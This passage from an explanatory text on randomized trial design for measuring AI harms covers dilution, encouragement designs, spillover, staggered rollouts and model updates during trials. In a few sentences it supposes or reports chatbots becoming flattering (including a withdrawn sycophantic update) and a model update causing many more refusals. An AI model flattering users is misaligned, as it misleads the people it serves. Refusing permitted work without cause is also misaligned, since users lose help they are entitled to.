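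Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people. If the rate without AI is 20 per 1,000, a trial in which everyone in one group uses an assistant and nobody in the other does needs about 21,000 people per group for 80% power. If low uptake and AI use among controls shrink the measured effect to a quarter of its size, the trial needs about 336,000 per group. Low uptake explains only part of the increase. If 60% of the first group and none of the controls used an assistant, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many people, rather than 16 times.

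### Why dilution makes a harmful system look safe

A company running a safety trial usually hopes to find no difference, so dilution helps it, unlike in a trial of a drug's benefits, where the company has to show a difference.

Suppose the company has agreed beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 2 per 1,000, its non-inferiority margin. With 200,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 per 1,000. The assistant would pass, even though it harms the people whose use it changed at twice the tolerated rate. A larger trial would not help, because the interval would only narrow around 1 per 1,000.

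Whether that result is misleading depends on what it is used to decide. If the company cancels its launch, 35% of these people will use a competitor's assistant anyway, so 1 per 1,000 is the correct estimate of the harm the launch adds. A regulator making decisions about AI assistants in general needs the larger number. If five companies each test an assistant while the other four stay on the market, all five can report little added harm even if the assistants together cause a lot.

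The arithmetic also changes if the products differ. Suppose the competitor's assistant raises distress by 7 per 1,000 instead of 4, and its users all switch when the company offers its own. The difference between the groups is then

0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × (4 − 7) = −0.05 per 1,000

The trial finds practically nothing, because the harm to new users and the relief to people who left a worse product cancel out.

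A company running a rollout therefore has to find out what AI its control group is using, which it can't learn from its own logs. It could at least ask both groups about their use of other assistants, as Zhao and colleagues did in the withdrawal experiment.

### Encouragement designs and the complier effect

If a system is already available to everyone, researchers can randomize encouragement instead of access. They might give a random half of the participants a free month, a reminder or a short lesson, and leave everyone free to use the system or not. Encouragement typically produces a modest difference in use, as in the example above, and researchers can divide by that difference to undo the dilution:

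complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in use = 1 / 0.25 = 4 per 1,000

Compliers are the people who use the system if encouraged and not otherwise. Nobody can identify individual compliers, but under certain assumptions the division gives the average effect on them.

Encouragement must be assigned at random and must change how many people use the system. It must not make anyone less likely to use the system, as an irritating reminder might, and one person's encouragement must not affect another person's outcome. The most fragile assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that encouragement affects the outcome only by changing use. An email suggesting that people talk to the assistant when they feel low might make readers more aware of feeling low. If the email alone raised reported distress by 0.5 per 1,000, the estimated complier effect would rise by 2 per 1,000, because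 researchers divide the whole difference in outcomes, including this error, by the 0.25 difference in use between the groups.

Researchers can partly check this assumption on people the treatment could not have reached. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with an intervention that activated only when users opened an app late at night. Assignment should not have affected users who never did so, and an effect among them would have suggested that assignment worked through some other route. For the email, researchers could similarly check for an effect among people who received it but could not use the assistant.

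Errors in measuring use also bias the estimated complier effect. If 35% of controls use an assistant but only 20% admit it, the measured difference in use between the groups is 40 percentage points instead of 25, and the estimated effect is 2.5 instead of 4.

The division doesn't recover the lost precision. With 200,000 people per group, the interval for the complier effect runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 per 1,000. The estimate also leaves out people who would use AI with or without the offer of a free month, such as someone who already talks to a chatbot every night. These people may be at the greatest risk.

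### When people refuse to be controls

Participants may also refuse to go without AI when researchers ask them to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a trial of AI coding tools. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer). METR started the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

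By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks to the study. One avoided submitting any that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers gave up on tasks after learning they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

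The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change since early 2025.

METR's random assignment balanced the tasks that developers submitted, but it provided no information about the tasks they held back. Unfinished tasks are a more serious flaw because developers abandoned them after assignment. If developers drop the hardest tasks when they have to work without AI, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier, and AI looks less useful than it is.

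METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, might persuade more people to comply. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but they would no longer choose their own tasks. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join and the trial would have less statistical power. METR also plans to use observational data, questionnaires and automated evaluations of AI agents.

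Refusals would be a bigger problem in a study of chatbot dependence, because the people least willing to give up a chatbot are the ones researchers most need to study. This is a good reason to randomize at launch, because people find it much easier to wait for a product they have never used than to give up one that has become part of their working day.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Even when controls use no AI themselves, other people's use can affect them. An employee may rely on a shared report that contains a false figure from a colleague's AI assistant. A student may copy a friend's habit of handing in unchecked work. A shopkeeper may lose customers to a competitor who uses an AI pricing tool.

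These spillovers can bias a trial in either direction, as in the earlier examples of chatbot memory and ambulance dispatch. Errors that spread to controls narrow the gap between the groups, while competition widens it.

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with interference, since one person's vaccination can protect another. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* summarizes definitions by the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran that also apply to AI. In the invented example below, an assistant introduces errors into its users' work, and some spread through shared documents. The figures are the number of serious mistakes per 1,000 decisions in regions where different shares of workers have the assistant.

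| Share of workers with the assistant | Workers without it | Workers with it | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | – | 10 |
| 25% | 11.5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| 75% | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16 |

In a region where half the workers have the assistant,

direct effect = workers with it − workers without it in the same region = 15 − 13 = 2

spillover effect = workers without it − workers in a region with no assistants = 13 − 10 = 3

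total effect = direct effect + spillover effect = 15 − 10 = 5

Hudgens and Halloran also define an overall effect, which compares everyone in the region with everyone in a region without the assistant. Here the safety effect of deploying the assistant to half the workers is 14 − 10 = 4.

A trial that randomized individual workers within any of these regions would estimate the direct effect, 2 per 1,000. If the pattern in the table continued to 100%, the rate would reach 18 per 1,000, so deploying the assistant to everyone would add 8 per 1,000, four times the trial's estimate. Researchers who study online platforms call this difference between everyone and nobody having the system the "total treatment effect", but "full-deployment effect" is a clearer name.

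### Two-stage randomization

Researchers can estimate both direct and spillover effects in one trial by randomizing twice. They first randomly assign each region a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and then choose the people at random within the region. They estimate the direct effect by comparing people with and without the system in the same region, and the spillover effect by comparing people without it across regions with different shares.

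*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras in which researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to treat, then selected the households. They expected the programme to influence neighbours, because it aimed to change community norms as well as individual behaviour.

The analysis depends on two assumptions. Partial interference means that people affect others in their own village but not in other villages. Stratified interference means that a person's outcome depends on the proportion of households around them that are treated, but not on which households those are. These assumptions are easier to accept for villages than for AI users. Documents and customers cross regional borders, and if harm reaches the regions with no assistants, the trial will underestimate the spillover. Which workers have the assistant may also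 matter a great deal, for instance if one of them writes the template that everybody else copies.

The design is also expensive. The precision of the spillover estimate depends mostly on the number of regions, and dividing 40 regions among four treated shares leaves only ten for each. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials. Shekhar and Howard scored designs for online platforms by operating cost on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave ordinary randomization of users 0.10 and the group that includes designs with varying treated shares 0.70 to 0.90. A company that sells an assistant to employers could use the design more easily than most, by offering the assistant to a quarter of the staff at some workplaces and three quarters at others.

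### Extrapolating from a partial rollout

A staged release also treats a different share of the population at each stage. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to estimate the effect of full deployment from the results at these stages, without knowing who affects whom.

Let F(x) be the average rate of harm in the whole population, including people without the system, when a random share x of people has the system. The effect of full deployment is F(1) − F(0). The company measures F before launch and at a few small shares, fits a curve through the points and extends it to x = 1.

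The shape of the curve depends on how the effects of different people's use combine. If each colleague with an assistant adds a fixed amount to a worker's mistakes, regardless of who else has one, F is a straight line. Some mistakes may happen only when two particular colleagues both have assistants, because each assumes the other has checked the report. The chance that both have one is x², so F also has an x² term. If no harm depends on a combination of more than β people, F is a polynomial of degree at most β, and β + 1 measurements are enough to determine it.

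Now suppose a company finds 10 cases of harm per 1,000 people before launch, 11 when 10% of people have the system, and 12.4 when 20% do. A line through the first two points rises by 1 for every 10% of people, so it predicts a rate of 20 at full deployment, an effect of 10 per 1,000. A quadratic curve through all three points is

F(x) = 10 + 8x + 20x²

It predicts a rate of 38, which is an effect of 28 per 1,000. The two curves differ by only 0.4 at a share of 20%, but one predicts nearly three times as much harm as the other.

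The quadratic estimate is a weighted sum of the three measurements:

28 = 35 × 10 − 80 × 11 + 45 × 12.4

The large weights magnify small errors. If the middle measurement had been 11.2 instead of 11, the estimate would have been 12 instead of 28. Even if the company measured harm in a fresh random sample of a million people at each stage, sampling error alone would give the quadratic estimate a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 48. The linear estimate's interval would run from about 7 to 13, but it would be valid only if the true relationship were linear.

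According to *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025), extrapolation multiplies the variance by (β/p)^(2β), where β is the degree of the fitted polynomial and p is the largest share of the population treated. With 20% of the population treated, the factor is 25 for a line and 10,000 for a quadratic. Treating half the population would reduce the quadratic's factor to 256.

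The method also assumes that each person responds only to a limited set of other people, although nobody has to know who is in that set. The degree β must be known and small, which rules out most tipping points. For example, if managers stop checking reports once most of their team uses AI, measurements at 10% and 20% won't show this change.

The assumptions about time are at least as demanding. The network of people must stay the same, each stage must last long enough for its effects to appear, and the rate must not change for reasons other than the rollout. Suppose the true relationship is linear, with rates of 10, 11 and 12, but an upsetting news story raises the last measurement to 12.4. The quadratic will then estimate an effect of 28, when the true effect is 10.

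Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for such changes by subtracting the change among people who remain at their baseline throughout. This works only if the system hasn't affected those people indirectly. In the table of mistakes at work, the rate among workers without the assistant rises from 10 to 11.5 when a quarter of their colleagues get it. Subtracting that rise would remove the spillover the company wants to measure.

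In the paper's simulations, the method was unbiased, while simpler estimators were far off. But the simulated outcomes had no measurement noise, and the method used the correct degree. When the degree is unknown, Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low one, which helps keep the estimate stable. Here, that means reporting 10 instead of 28, which is the optimistic choice for a safety decision.

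A company with these three measurements should report both predictions and use them to plan the next stage, rather than approve full deployment based on the line. At a share of 40%, the line predicts 14 cases per 1,000 and the quadratic predicts 16.4, a difference that a large survey could detect. Raising the share to 40% exposes more people to a possible harm, so the company may prefer to do it in a few regions.

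Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues propose a similar design. A company willing to treat 20% of people could first select 40% of the population and then treat up to half of those selected. The estimate needs less extrapolation because the treated shares are higher within the selected group. But it is biased because some people in the group have contacts outside it who never get the system. If every spillover is harmful, this bias makes the estimate too low. Selecting whole communities reduces the bias because fewer relationships cross the group's boundary.

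### Testing for interference as the share grows

A company can test for interference instead of estimating the full-deployment effect. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that, without interference, the gap between treated people and controls should stay roughly constant as the treated share grows.

Their simplest test uses two stages of a rollout. Researchers pair each person who had the feature in both stages with someone who had it in neither, and calculate how much the average gap in outcomes changed between the stages. They then swap the two stages' data in a random selection of pairs, recalculate the change, and repeat this many times. If few of the shuffled datasets show as large a change as the real one, interference is a likely explanation.

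LinkedIn usually releases features to 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users before a main test at 50%, and it runs this check after the 25% stage. One new feature improved the information that advertisers use to choose whom to target. When few members had the feature, they received many more advertisements than other members. The gap shrank as more members got it, because the advertisers' total budget hardly grew. LinkedIn has a separate system that avoids such interference by splitting the advertising market into two halves, but that system can run only one experiment at a time, so the company uses the check to decide which experiments need it most. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) reports that another platform ran the same kind of test and often found that engagement effects grew with the share of users treated, as one would expect when users share things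 with each other.

The simple test can miss a spillover that matters for safety if it affects both groups equally. In the table of mistakes at work, the gap between workers with and without the assistant is 2 at every share, so the test would find nothing, although the spillover reaches 4.5. The test assumes that any change common to both groups comes from the passage of time. It also assumes that effects don't carry over from one stage to the next, so a harm that builds up over months of use would widen the gap and look like interference.

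Han and colleagues offer a more general test that needs neither assumption. It checks whether outcomes changed more for people whose contacts got the feature. Researchers have to guess who those contacts are. A wrong guess won't cause false alarms, but it may cause the test to miss real interference.

### When interference changes the decision

Interference doesn't always lead to a bad decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a marketplace where customers compete for a limited number of listings. If a change moves bookings in the same direction however many listings are free, an ordinary test keeps its usual rate of false alarms. It also detects real effects more often than a corrected test, because competition exaggerates the difference between the groups. If the direction depends on how many listings are free, the ordinary test can be badly misleading.

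The reassuring half of this result does not apply to harms that spread to the control group, because they shrink the gap between the groups and make an ordinary test more likely to miss them. A company deciding whether a harm is tolerable also needs to know its size, and Johari and colleagues consider a correction essential for estimating that.

Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, describe a case in which an ordinary analysis missed a problem. They reanalysed two confidential field experiments on a service in which providers share customers, as drivers do in ride-hailing. In the first, with about 7,000 providers, the ordinary analysis found no significant change in the metric that would decide the launch. They found a significant deterioration when they used records of which providers served the same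 customers, and also when they ignored those records and modelled how outcomes evolved as the rollout progressed.

The two methods are very different, so their agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true effect and both could be wrong. In the second experiment, no method found a significant change in that metric.

### Models that learn from both groups

Two groups of users can affect each other without any contact if the company trains its models on data from both. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the result symbiosis bias. The paper studied a test on a large recommendation system in which randomly chosen countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content, while control countries kept the old one. People in control countries engaged more with such content if their country's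 viewing before the test had overlapped more with that of treated countries, probably because the control algorithm learned about the new content from users in treated countries.

A chatbot company that retrains its models on users' ratings could have the same problem. If users rate a flattering new version highly and the company trains both versions on those ratings, the old version will become more flattering too. The difference in harm between the groups will shrink while harm rises in both.

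The obvious remedy is to train each version only on data from its own group. But if 5% of users have the new version, it gets a nineteenth as much data as the old one and may perform worse for that reason alone. One solution Brennan and colleagues describe is to compare two equal-sized groups and exclude all other users from both the training and the comparison.

Shared data can even make the worse system look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for simple recommendation algorithms. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far can get stuck on a mediocre option, because it never tries the others. If it shares data with an algorithm that does try them, it learns which options are better without having to show its own users untested ones. It can then win the test but do badly once the company deploys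 it alone. One warning sign is overall results getting worse as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. In a safety rollout, the equivalent would be a rise in harm across all users as more of them get the seemingly safer version.

For advertising auctions, *BAFF* (2026) proposes measuring this bias directly. A reference model first serves all traffic for two days, so that its training data comes from no other model. The next two days generate mixed data. The researchers then compare models side by side for three days, giving each a fifth of the traffic. A week is long enough to measure advertising metrics but much too short to measure a harm like dependence.

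### Algorithm adaptation bias

People and businesses also adapt to a system once it is widespread, and a small trial gives them little reason to. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

bias = effect measured while a small share of users has the new version − effect of giving it to everyone

Zheng and Zhao's examples come from Roblox, an online gaming platform. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in A/B tests before launch, but analyses after launch found an improvement. One possible reason is that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, which was hardly worth doing while few users could see it. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did consistently better after launch than in tests. But Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and do not explain how the later analyses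 separated the effects of the new features from those of other changes over time.

Small trials could lead companies to reject good features, and they could also miss harms, because some effects appear only once many people have a feature. Imagine an assistant that can make payments. While 1% of people have it, few criminals will bother to learn how to trick it, and a well-run trial will correctly find little fraud. Once everyone has it, learning to trick it becomes worthwhile.

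Zheng and Zhao recommend giving half of users the new version at one stage of the rollout, and comparing the effects estimated when different shares of users have it. That would help with the payment assistant, but criminals who learned to exploit it might also become better at defrauding people without it. Comparing users within the same market would miss this harm. The company could instead launch fully in some randomly chosen countries, hold back in others, and wait long enough for the criminals to adapt. Even this would underestimate the harm if the same gangs work across borders.

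## Trends over time and models that change during the trial

In a stepped-wedge rollout, more clinics or regions have the AI system in each period than in the one before. Other things also change over those months, such as the season, staffing and the other software people use, and researchers who don't account for these changes will attribute their effects to the system. The system may change too, because AI companies often update their models, system prompts and safeguards during a trial.

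### How a trend can look like an effect

A secular trend is a change in the outcome over time that would have happened even without the intervention. Suppose three clinics switch to an AI system, one at the start of each of periods 2, 3 and 4. Without the system, the rate of harm at every clinic would have been 10 per 1,000 visits in period 1, then 12, 14 and 16, because a shortage of nurses is getting worse. The system adds 3 harms per 1,000 visits at each clinic that uses it.

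| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10, without AI | 15, with AI | 17, with AI | 19, with AI |
| Clinic B | 10, without AI | 12, without AI | 17, with AI | 19, with AI |
| Clinic C | 10, without AI | 12, without AI | 14, without AI | 19, with AI |

The six entries with AI average 17.7 and the six without it average 11.3, so the system seems to add 6.3 per 1,000. More than half of that comes from the nursing shortage, because most of the entries with AI are from later periods, when the background rate was higher. Comparing clinics within the same period, as in the earlier stepped-wedge example, gives the correct effect of 3 per 1,000 in both period 2 (15 − 12) and period 3 (17 − 14).

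Period 4 again has no control group, so its rate of 19 could be a background of 16 plus an effect of 3, or a background of 10 plus an effect of 9.

### The standard regression

Analysts commonly use a regression that Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, introduced. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, write it as

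Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here Yᵢⱼₖ is the outcome of person k in cluster i during period j. The other terms are:

- μ, the average outcome in period 1, before any cluster has the system
- βⱼ, the period effect, which is how far the background in period j has moved since period 1
- δ, the treatment effect, which counts only when Xᵢⱼ is 1, meaning that cluster i has the system in period j
- αᵢ, the cluster effect, which is how much better or worse than average cluster i always is
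- εᵢⱼₖ, the remaining variation between people

In the example, μ is 10, the four period effects are 0, 2, 4 and 6, δ is 3, and every cluster effect is 0.

The equation contains strong assumptions. The period effect is the same for every cluster, so all the clinics must share one trend. The treatment effect is the same in every clinic, appears in full during the first period of use, and never changes afterward. A clinic that starts out worse than average must stay worse by the same amount.

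Suppose the clinics don't share a trend, and the background rate at one of them rises by 4 per period instead of 2. If the random draw puts that clinic first, the comparisons within periods 2 and 3 give an average effect of 5. If it comes second, they give 3.5, and if it comes last, they give 0.5. The three results average 3, so the method is right on average over many repetitions, but a company runs its trial only once. With dozens of clinics, the ones with steep trends would probably be spread fairly evenly over the start dates. Analysts can also add a random term for each cluster in each period, which allows the clusters' rates to change differently over time.

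### Effects that grow or fade with use

The assumption that an effect stays constant over time is hard to defend for many AI systems. People may talk to a new chatbot late into the night for two weeks and then lose interest, so any harm from lost sleep would fade. Because of this novelty effect, a short trial would overstate the lasting harm.

The effect of an AI tool can also change as people learn to use it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of how much AI improves human performance. One expected that a complete novice would gain little from generative AI at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. That would be good news in a trial of medical staff learning to use a diagnostic tool, but in a trial of whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, it would mean that testing novices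 for one day understates the danger.

Dependence and loss of skill are likely to build up slowly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring such harms with the same instruments in both groups, and notes that some may emerge only after sustained use or after the tool is removed.

### How the standard regression can get the sign wrong

Kenny and colleagues worked out what the standard regression estimates when the effect depends on exposure time, the time since a cluster started using the system. The result is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add up to 1, but some of them can be negative. For a trial with three start dates and four periods, one realistic set of weights gives

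expected estimate = (15 × effect in first period of use + 2 × effect in second − 3 × effect in third) / 14

Suppose the system does no harm in a clinic's first period of use, adds 1 per 1,000 in the second and adds 8 in the third, as staff gradually lose their skills. The average over the three exposure times is still 3. With the same nursing shortage as before, the rates are:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
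|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10, without AI | 12, with AI | 15, with AI | 24, with AI |
| Clinic B | 10, without AI | 12, without AI | 14, with AI | 17, with AI |
| Clinic C | 10, without AI | 12, without AI | 14, without AI | 16, with AI |

The regression gives (0 + 2 − 24) / 14, or about −1.6, so an analyst would report that the system prevents 1.6 cases of harm per 1,000 visits, although it never prevents any.

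The mistake comes from period 4, when all three clinics have the system. Because the regression allows only one size of effect, it can fit clinic A's high rate only by assigning A a permanently higher baseline rate. Compared with that baseline, A's results in periods 2 and 3 look surprisingly good. A had the system in those periods and C did not, so the regression attributes those good results to the system.

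This error grows with the number of patients per clinic. The weights depend on the share of variation in a clinic's average for one period that comes from lasting differences between clinics rather than chance differences between patients. The weights above assume this share is one half. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, Kenny and colleagues calculate a share of 0.34 for 10 patients per clinic in each period, and 0.72 for 50. As the share approaches 1, the estimate in the example moves from −1.6 to −2.3.

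Kenny and colleagues also found large differences in real data. One trial removed weekend health services from 12 hospital wards in Australia. The estimated effect was a stay about 12% longer with the standard regression and about 26% longer with one that let the effect vary with exposure time. The other trial, in Washington State, offered treatment to the sexual partners of people with chlamydia or gonorrhoea without first examining the partners. The odds ratio for infection was 0.95 with the standard regression (95% confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.04) and 1.17 with the more flexible one (0.93 to 1.46). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but a reader who saw only the first estimate would think the programme probably helped a little.

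Even small variation in the effect can make a trial's confidence interval unreliable. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, calculated how much the effect can vary before the 95% confidence interval contains the true average less than 90% of the time. For a common version of the regression, the limit is a typical deviation of only about 12% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. For the version described above, it is at most 26%. Adding clusters does not raise these limits. In the Australian trial, the estimated variation was about five times the limit.

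Analysts who use the simple regression whenever a test finds no variation can go wrong, because the test may miss it. Halkiewicz and Alexeev tested for variation in a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 health facilities. They detected none, but their test had only a 37% chance of detecting variation bad enough to halve the interval's coverage.

### Estimating an effect that changes

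The most direct alternative is to give the regression a separate effect for each exposure time and then average them. In the example, periods 2 and 3 show that the system has no effect in its first period of use. Clinic C starts using the system in period 4, so its rate of 16 must be the background rate, and clinic A's rate of 24 must include 8 from the system. The regression recovers the correct effects of 0, 1 and 8.

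This flexibility reduces precision. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite research showing that a trial commonly needs 1.5 to 3 times as many people to keep the same statistical power. As a compromise, Kenny and colleagues suggest letting the effect vary at first but holding it constant after a chosen time. This gives narrower intervals, but it would be a poor choice for measuring dependence if the harm were still growing when the trial ended.

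Another method compares clinics that have the system only with clinics that are still waiting. The analyst takes the change at a treated clinic since before it switched, and subtracts the change at a waiting clinic over the same dates. For clinic A in period 3, this gives

(15 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 1

This method, called difference-in-differences, doesn't require the effect to be constant, but it still requires the clinics to share a trend. In period 4 there is no clinic to compare clinic A with, so the method can estimate the effects of 0 and 1 but not the effect of 8.

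A fourth clinic that waited until after the trial would solve the problem. Its rate would rise from 10 to 16 while clinic A's rose from 10 to 24, a difference of 8. Halkiewicz and Alexeev studied a similar change to a trial with 24 clusters and five periods. When every cluster switched during the trial, the variance of the flexible estimate was 2.27 times that of the standard one. Keeping four clusters waiting reduced the ratio to 1.52. For harms that take months to appear, having a few clusters wait throughout is probably worth more than reaching everyone slightly sooner.

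### When the AI model changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial, because researchers usually depend on a provider that can update it at any time. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity study when the team began to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The provider had updated it, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Changes to system prompts, safety filters and connected tools can have similar effects and are often unannounced. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews mostly reflect outsiders' views of the problem. A company running its own trial could at least record every change.

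Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach some participants before others from updates that reach everyone at once. A staggered update gives people in the same group different treatments on the same day, so the trial no longer has one well-defined intervention. With a simultaneous update, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it estimates the effect of a system that changed during the trial.

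A stepped-wedge trial can still miss the effect of an update that reaches everyone at once. In the first example, the system adds 3 per 1,000. If an update at the start of period 4 raised this to 9, all three clinics would have a rate of 25. Because no clinic would still be waiting for the system, the standard regression would treat the extra 6 as part of the background trend and still estimate an effect of 3. That estimate would be correct for the old version, but the company would not learn from the trial that the new version does three times as much harm.

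An update changes the effect on a particular date, however long each clinic has been using the system. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, call this variation by calendar time, and they show that analysts can get badly wrong estimates by using the wrong time scale. They simulated a trial with 18 clusters and ten periods in which the effect fell from 6 in period 2 to zero by period 7, as might happen if a company gradually repaired a harmful fault. The true average was about 1.3, but a regression based on exposure time gave a negative estimate on average. When the effect instead grew with exposure, a regression based on calendar time also gave a negative estimate on average, although no true effect was below zero.

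The data may not show which time scale is right. Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Australian hospital trial using each one and could not tell which estimates were correct. Standard measures of fit favoured the calendar-time regression, but the published figures imply that it used fewer patients because it leaves out the last period, so the two regressions cannot be compared on those measures. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the time scale beforehand, based on what researchers know about the intervention.

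In an AI rollout, there is often reason to expect the effect to vary with both length of use and calendar date, because dependence grows with exposure and updates arrive on particular dates. According to Lee and colleagues, statisticians don't yet understand well how regressions that allow both kinds of variation behave. A parallel-group trial largely avoids the choice of regression. Everyone in the treated group starts together, so length of use and calendar time advance together, and the three regressions give the same average effect when every cluster and period has the same number of people. Researchers still can't separate the effect of longer use from that of an update, but they can measure the combined effect up to the last day.

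If a company can decide which clusters get which version, it can treat the versions as separate interventions. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) provides regression models for such trials, in which each intervention's effect can vary with exposure time. These models would help less with an update that reaches every cluster overnight, because the old and new versions would never be in use on the same day.

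### When the comparison changes

The control group's tools can also improve. If a competitor releases an equally harmful free assistant halfway through a trial and many people in the control group adopt it, the measured effect will shrink from then on. An analyst could easily mistake this contamination for users learning to avoid the harm.

A gradual change of this kind is especially easy to miss across a series of trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called it a "boiling frog" problem. If each trial compares a new system with whatever people ordinarily use that year, small increases in harm can add up unnoticed, as they can over a series of A/B tests. Reporting the control group's rate of harm, as well as the difference between the groups, would reveal the drift.

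Other teams at the company may be testing changes on the same users. In a trial that assigns individuals, randomizing each experiment separately spreads the other teams' changes about equally over both groups. In a switchback, which turns a system on and off in one city, another team's test could by chance coincide with most of the "on" blocks. In their work on ride-hailing, Xiong and colleagues show that randomly choosing when each block starts and ends reduces the error from overlapping experiments.

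Some experiments must also allow for changing contacts between people. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) divides a trial into blocks of time. At the start of each block, researchers group people who can currently affect each other and randomly assign each group. The analysis counts a person's outcome on a given day only if that person and all their contacts had the same assignment over the previous r days.

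This design allows background conditions to drift in any way at all, but past treatment must lose its influence quickly. If t is the number of days in which that influence shrinks to about a third, and outcomes run from 0 to 1, the bias is at most

e^(−r/t)

With a t of 2 days, looking back 14 days keeps the bias below 0.001. With a t of 60 days, which is plausible for dependence on a chatbot, the bias is only guaranteed to be below 0.79, which is almost useless. Jia and colleagues also assume that the treatment doesn't affect who is in contact with whom. That is reasonable for an algorithm that sets taxi fares, but not for a chatbot that might lead people to see less of their friends.

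### Freezing a version or testing the policy

A company that expects to update its system during a trial can freeze one version for the participants or give them whatever version is current, and this choice determines which effect the trial estimates.

A trial of a frozen version might estimate the effect of the March version over six months, compared with waiting. The treatment is clearly defined, and researchers can examine that version afterward to find out why it caused any harm. Outside researchers need the provider's help to run such a trial. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label every version and configuration. Freezing a version also has the drawbacks of a long-term holdback, since participants may leave and the company can't withhold urgent safety fixes.

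A trial of the policy estimates the effect of supplying the current version from March to September, including any updates. This is what a hospital buys when it subscribes to an AI service, since it usually can't choose to keep the March version. This kind of trial also suits slow harms. If dependence takes a year to develop and the company replaces its model every three months, users become dependent on a succession of models, and a trial of any one model would not reproduce that sequence.

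The drawback is that the result is an average across versions. Suppose the version in use for the first three months adds 1 case per 1,000 users each month and its replacement adds 5 each month for the next three. The trial's result would be 3, which is too high for the first version and too low for the one now in use. Monthly results, published with the dates of the updates, would show the increase, though some of the later cases could still be delayed effects of the first version. Brief problems could also go undetected. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025 within a week, so a trial with monthly questionnaires might have missed its effects.

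A company with enough users can do both by randomly assigning people to three groups. The invented figures below are cases of severe distress per 1,000 users after six months.

| Group | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Waits for the system | 20 |
| Keeps the March version | 22 |
| Always has the current version | 25 |

The March version adds 2 cases and the updates add 3 more, so the policy as a whole adds 5. To detect the difference of 2 per 1,000 with 80% power, this design would need about 81,000 users in each group. A company that can run only two groups should usually test the policy, because that is closer to what its users will get. It should also keep copies of every version so that researchers can investigate a bad result.

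### How long a result stays valid

The tool in the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o. By the time the results appeared in 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models, and a clinic that read the results and adopted a similar tool would probably get one of those. Repeating the trial with a newer model would be harder than rerunning a benchmark because researchers would have to recruit a new group of participants, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out.

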